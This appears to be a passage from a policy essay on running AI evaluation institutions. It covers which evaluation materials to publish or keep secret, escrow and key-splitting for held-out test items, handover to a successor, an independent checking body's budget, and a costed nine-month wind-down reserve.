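### What to publish, and how to pass on the rest

An evaluation operator has a stronger reason for secrecy than CanLII, because publication ruins a held-out test item. But if everything is secret, outsiders have to trust the operator as they would otherwise have to trust the developer. I would divide the material like this:

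| Material | Who may have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software, scoring rules and a list of what the suite covers | Everyone | Others can find mistakes or rebuild the service |
| Accounts, funders, conflicts of interest and terms of access | Everyone | Readers can judge who might have influenced a result |
| Scores, error margins and retired items | Everyone | Researchers can check old findings |
| Held-out items and full records of tests that use them | A few staff and the institutions holding copies | A leak would make later scores unreliable |
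| Developers' confidential documents | People named in the access agreement | The operator has no right to pass them on |

POSI does not discuss secret test items. It does recommend a written policy for private or sensitive data, particularly when the data passes to another organisation, and an operator can apply the same idea to its held-out items:

1. **Record each batch when it is finished.** The operator publishes a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one question would change the code, so a successor can later prove that it received the original items.
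2. **Deposit encrypted copies.** Two institutions in different countries each hold the file but cannot read it.
3. **Divide the key.** Three trustees each hold a part, and any two parts together unlock the file. If each trustee had a 5% chance of losing their part, independently of the others, the chance of losing access would be only 0.7%. One dishonest trustee could not read the items alone.
4. **Rehearse once a year.** Two trustees unlock a copy, and staff use it to repeat an old test. If the score differs by more than chance would explain, something is missing from the files or the instructions.
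5. **Transfer the items with a list of everyone who has seen them.** The successor can then check for leaks by comparing models' scores on the old items and on a new batch.

The National Archives keeps a separate backup copy of its digital records, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026).

A successor does not automatically inherit the operator's access to private models. If Anthropic has agreed to show documents to one operator, that operator cannot hand them to another without permission. The access agreement should name acceptable successors in advance, or at least oblige the developer to consider a proposed successor within a fixed time. Otherwise the operator has to return or destroy the documents, and its successor must negotiate access from the beginning.

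### One institution or several

A single national institution would be cheaper than several and would give every model comparable scores. But it would be easier for a government to capture, and its mistakes could go unnoticed for years.

A second collection makes it easier to find gaps in the first. In legal publishing, researchers took 5,408 judgments of England's Administrative Court from a commercial database and found only 55% of them on BAILII. Most of the missing judgments had been delivered orally, and somebody had to pay to transcribe them. BAILII and Find Case Law are less useful as checks on each other, because BAILII now gets its new English judgments from the National Archives and would repeat any omission.

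Evaluators need to be independent of each other in the same practical sense. Two institutions that run the same items with the same software will make the same errors. Two complete suites, on the other hand, would cost twice as much. A smaller checking body might do most of the good:

| Cost of a checking body | Per year |
|---|---|
| 200 items of its own at $500 | $100,000 |
| 8 model runs at $5,000 | $40,000 |
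| One member of staff | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$340,000** |

This is about 15% of the $2.2 million budget in the earlier example of an evaluation suite. The checking body and the suite's operator should have different main funders, so that one cancelled grant cannot close both. The checking body would also be the obvious successor, since its staff would already understand the work. But the prospect of taking over gives it a reason to find fault with the operator, so it should have no say in whether a handover begins.

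### A nine-month wind-down

The original POSI recommended enough money for an orderly closure, which it put at 12 months in most cases. The adopters later removed the figure because, as POSI's notes on the revision explain, the right amount varies so much between organisations. An operator has to work out its own. If it spends $2.2 million a year and needs nine months to hand over its work, the reserve is:

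$2.2 million × 9 ÷ 12 = $1.65 million

It might spend the money as follows:

| Period | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | Announce the closure, invite successors and finish the items already on order | $550,000 |
| Months 4–6 | Sign the transfer, then run the same models alongside the successor and compare scores | $400,000 |
| Months 7–9 | Hand over the items, answer the new team's questions and deposit the public archive | $400,000 |
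| Closing costs | Redundancy pay, legal work and bonuses for staff who stay to the end | $300,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1.65 million** |

The cost falls after the third month because the operator stops buying new items. It keeps paying all six staff because the successor will need their knowledge. The bonuses are worth the money because the best people will find other jobs soon after the announcement.

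If items wear out twice as fast and the suite costs $2.8 million a year, the same calculation gives $2.1 million.

Directors will be tempted to delay the wind-down in the hope that one more funding application succeeds. If they wait three months with no income, they will spend $550,000 and have only six months' money left for a wind-down that takes nine. Under the rules, the wind-down should start automatically when the reserve and signed funding commitments together cover only nine months, and stopping it should require a vote. An automatic start will sometimes be a false alarm and may prompt a good employee to leave, but it will also show undecided funders that the deadline is real.

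Saving the reserve from a surplus equal to 10% of its costs, or $220,000 a year, would take the operator seven and a half years. It would do better to ask its first funders for the whole $1.65 million, since this is a one-off need that suits a one-off grant. The operator should keep the money in cash or government bonds rather than shares in AI companies, which could fall just when those companies' employees stop donating.

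If no suitable successor has come forward by the end of the third month, the operator can test every leading model one last time and then publish the results with all the held-out items. The items would soon be useless for measuring new models, but researchers could finally check how good they had been.
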